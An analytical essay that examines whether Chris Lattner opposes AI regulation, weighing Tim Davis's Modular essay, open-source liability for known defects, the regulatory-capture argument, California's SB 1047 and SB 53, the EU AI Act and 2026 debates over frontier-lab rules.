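Lattner does not seem to have said publicly whether he supports regulating or pausing AI. The case for calling him an opponent rests on one remark he made on the Lex Fridman Podcast and on an essay by his co-founder, Tim Davis.

Lattner said "I want that to go faster" about technologies that improve people's lives. Someone with that view might well dislike a six-month pause, though the pause letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Developers could have continued with nearly everything he hoped for, such as getting research into products "instead of being lost at NeurIPS", a large AI conference. He didn't expect AGI soon, which makes a pause look less urgent, but he never drew that conclusion himself.

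Lattner is calm about extinction, but he could still want AI regulation for known problems such as bias. Fortune (2024) warned against seeing California's debate over an AI safety bill as a fight between doomers and accelerationists, because many people want regulation for such problems.

Lattner's résumé lists four more podcasts from 2023: TWIML in June, then This Week in Startups, AI Chat and Latent Space in September. Their titles don't mention policy, and neither do the chapters of Latent Space's *Doing it the Hard Way*, which run from compilers to his lessons as a first-time founder. He could still have commented on regulation or a pause in passing, either in the audio or on X.

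He has called for one legal change, to copyright law rather than AI safety law. On the Refactoring Podcast he said copyright "needs to evolve", and he expected the legal process to take far longer than it should.

Lattner's name is also missing from two open letters where one might expect it. Meta (2023) gathered signatures for a statement supporting its release of the Llama models, which anyone could download. Fridman and a Qualcomm executive signed, but Lattner and Davis did not. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, but not Modular or Qualcomm. This is weak evidence, because people have many reasons for not signing letters, and Modular was changing owners that month.

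### Tim Davis's essay

*AI Regulation* (Davis, 2023) appeared on Modular's website on 26 September 2023. Davis writes in the first person and signs alone. At the end, he thanks Christopher Kauffman, Eric Johnson, Lattner "and others" for reviewing the post.

A reviewer might correct facts, suggest cuts, or object to the main argument without changing the author's mind. Authors often thank people who disagree with them, and Davis doesn't say what Lattner told him. Still, Lattner was chief executive, and he probably would not have let the company publish something he strongly objected to. So the thanks show that he read a draft and accepted its publication, but not that he holds any particular view in it.

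Davis first claims that AGI is "nowhere near close". He points out that the industry promised self-driving cars more than ten years earlier, that radiologists still have their jobs, and that the best consumer robot is a vacuum cleaner. Lattner had made similar points about cars and AGI a few months before. Davis also quotes Roy Amara's observation that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. He uses only the first half of the observation, but the second half is a reason to prepare early, especially since he expects a new law to take years.

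Davis argues that if AGI is far off, lawmakers should focus on the AI people already use, starting with existing laws on privacy, discrimination, copyright and exports. He notes that there is no single "Internet Act". His main example of success is Section 230, the American rule that protects websites from liability for what their users post. It is a good example of a narrow law, but an odd one of relying on existing laws, because Congress wrote it in 1996 specifically for the internet.

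He then turned to the EU AI Act, which was still a draft. He thought its definition of AI could include almost any method of prediction. He also quoted its ban on "subliminal techniques" and asked whether this would cover the buzz of an Apple Watch. It wouldn't, because the passage he quoted applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. He had a better point about recommender systems. The European Parliament's version did class those of the largest social media platforms as high-risk, but the final law dropped this.

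Davis concludes that rules should target what goes into AI systems and what comes out, "not individual developers or researchers". He would regulate training data through privacy and copyright law, computing power through export law, and products through discrimination law. He accepts that some bad actors will succeed under this approach. He doesn't discuss a pause.

He makes six proposals for the near term:

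1. Companies should voluntarily disclose how they research and develop AI, under a duty of care to find and reduce its ill effects.
2. Lawmakers should sort AI uses by risk and aim enforcement at particular uses. Davis mentions New York's rule that employers must tell job applicants when they use AI to review applications.
3. The industry should develop watermarks for AI-made content.
4. Services should tell people clearly when they collect data to train AI, and what the AI is for.
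5. The law should protect AI developers, and open-source developers in particular, from liability for what others do with their work.
6. Existing agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, should have the power to act at once against scams and discrimination.

Most of Davis's positions here are moderate. He opposes broad new AI statutes and new AI agencies, but he wants a fair amount of enforcement, and he is more willing than some opponents of regulation to control computing power through export law.

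### Liability for a known defect

In the fifth and most radical proposal, Davis wants it to be "incredibly difficult" to hold the developer of an open-source model liable for harm, "even if the model author knew the model was defective". He argues that users of open-source code should expect defects, which is why its licences offer it "as is".

This argument is strong when nobody knew about the defect. Someone who publishes a free model can't foresee every use of it, and fewer people would publish if every download brought the risk of a lawsuit. The company that puts the model into a product is usually in a better position to test it for that purpose.

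A known defect is different. Suppose a developer finds that a free model for calculating drug doses sometimes recommends ten times the right dose for children, and publishes it without mentioning the problem. A clinic tests the model carefully on 500 cases, happens to miss the fault, and harms a child. Under Davis's rule, all the liability would fall on the clinic, although the developer could have prevented the harm with a one-sentence warning.

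Davis says his rule is how liability has worked "for centuries in tort", the law of compensation for harm, but he is wrong about known dangers. Courts have generally been harder on a supplier who knows of a hidden danger and doesn't disclose it, in many cases even if the supplier lent the thing for free. Also, an "as is" licence is an agreement between the developer and the user, and the injured child was not a party to it.

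The proposal also fits badly with the rest of his essay. His first proposal includes a duty to identify and mitigate ill effects, which would mean little if a developer could identify one and safely ignore it. He also recommends model cards, documents that describe a model and its limits, in the fifth proposal itself. A narrower rule could build on these by protecting open-source developers who disclose the dangerous defects they know about. This would keep most of what Davis wants while placing very little burden on honest developers.

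Modular had a commercial interest here because it makes tooling and infrastructure, and Davis's protection covers people who create "models, software tooling, and infrastructure". That interest has since grown. Modular says its cloud service now sells access to popular open models, so a law that discouraged companies from releasing them would leave it with less to sell. This is a reason to check Davis's legal claims, though it doesn't make him wrong.

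### Does regulation protect the big companies?

Many opponents of AI regulation make the entrenchment argument. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist at Benchmark, gave a popular version of it in his talk *2,851 Miles* at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, in September 2023. He drew on the economist George Stigler, who held that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

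The argument is mostly about fixed costs. Suppose a law requires every AI company to spend $5 million a year on audits and lawyers. A company with $10 billion in revenue loses 0.05 percent of it. A start-up with $10 million in revenue loses half, and probably closes or never opens. The large company then has one less competitor at a small cost, so it may even lobby for the law.

Davis barely uses this argument. He worries that rules will stifle innovation, and he praises the disclosure work by OpenAI and Google. Someone persuaded by Gurley would distrust that work, since large companies can write voluntary standards to suit themselves as easily as they can lobby for laws.

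*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website of Jeremy Howard's fast.ai, is closer to Lattner's worry about who can afford to train models. It argues that safety rules could concentrate power in a few hands, while open models let more people find and counter threats. But it also supports regulating high-risk applications, as the EU was proposing to do, so someone who fears concentrated power can still favour part of the law that alarmed Davis. When Lattner complained to Analytics India Magazine that companies like Google and OpenAI dominated AI, he offered Modular's software as the remedy and didn't mention any law.

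Lawmakers can answer the entrenchment argument by exempting small companies. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, undergo audits and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The final version covered only models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) such a model would have taken on these duties only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

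If a large lab spends $200 million on an open-weight model above the compute threshold, it has to comply. A start-up that spends $200,000 adapting the model to read X-rays does not, and neither does one that spends $60 million training its own model from scratch. A company that spends $12 million on fine-tuning might have to comply, but a company with that much to spend is unlikely to be a tiny start-up.

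The large labs also seemed able to afford the safety testing. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* said testing would probably add less than one percent to the cost of training a GPT-5-level model, and that all the big companies except Meta were already doing similar tests. One percent of a $300 million training run is $3 million, which many start-ups couldn't pay, but they aren't training models that expensive.

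The newsletter From the New World objected that an earlier draft of the bill also covered models with "similar performance" to the largest ones. A start-up that matched the leaders with far less computation would have faced the same rules. This was a good objection, and legislators removed the performance test before they passed the bill.

The other reply is harder to answer. The *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill predicted a "downstream chilling effect" on small businesses. An exempt start-up still needs a model to build on, so the law would hurt it if Meta stopped publishing open-weight models for fear of being sued over what others did with them. A size threshold doesn't prevent this. It is unclear how much this would have mattered, because Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his reasons was almost the opposite of the entrenchment argument. He thought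 a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must publish basic information about their models and report serious safety incidents. Start-ups that train only models below the threshold have no duties under these rules, so it would be very hard to show that SB 53 keeps small companies out of the market.

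The EU AI Act protects small companies less. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, but its rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for. A ten-person company that sells software for screening job applicants has to meet those rules however little computation it used. The Act does offer small firms some relief, such as simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines.

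In California, Lattner's radiologist could adapt an open-weight model to her scans without coming near either threshold. If she sold the tool in Europe, it would normally count as a high-risk system, because diagnostic software already needs outside approval as a medical device. The cost of complying could well keep a tool for a rare disease off the market. But there is a good reason for the rule, since a tool that misses tumours is equally harmful whether a large or a small company made it.

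### The dispute in 2026

The EU has since tightened its oversight of general-purpose AI models and postponed its rules for high-risk systems. As of 2 August 2026, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

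Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month. This suggests that the Act has not protected the leading companies so far.

The US debate is now about legislation for frontier labs that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training. He also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei supports regulation but opposes a general pause, so even if Lattner also opposed a pause, that would not show what he thinks of regulation.

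David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Gurley made the same complaint, that an industry ends up controlling its own regulation. Sacks has some grounds for suspicion, because Anthropic could easily afford the testing and would probably have a lot of influence over how the tests worked.

But parts of the plan would do little to protect a market leader. Suppose one lab is four months ahead of its nearest rival. If it waits 90 days and the rival doesn't, its lead shrinks to about a month. If both have to wait, the lead stays about the same, but the leader loses three months of progress. Sacks's criticism fits the power to block training better. A newcomer would need to satisfy officials who understand frontier models, and many people with that knowledge work, or used to work, at the existing labs.

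Thresholds would help here too, as long as they stayed where lawmakers set them. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz discussed another proposed bill whose full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. An early reader concluded that the bill would not kill open source, but noticed that the regulator could move the thresholds. A start-up that is exempt today would have to trust future officials to keep it exempt, unless legislators fixed the numbers in the statute. But training methods improve, so a fixed threshold that makes sense in 2026 may miss dangerous models in 2029.

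Lattner does not appear to have commented on Amodei's plan, Sacks's reply or the European rules. When Qualcomm announced in June that it was buying Modular, he said he hoped to help grow "an open ecosystem that broadens participation", but he was talking about software that runs on many kinds of chip.
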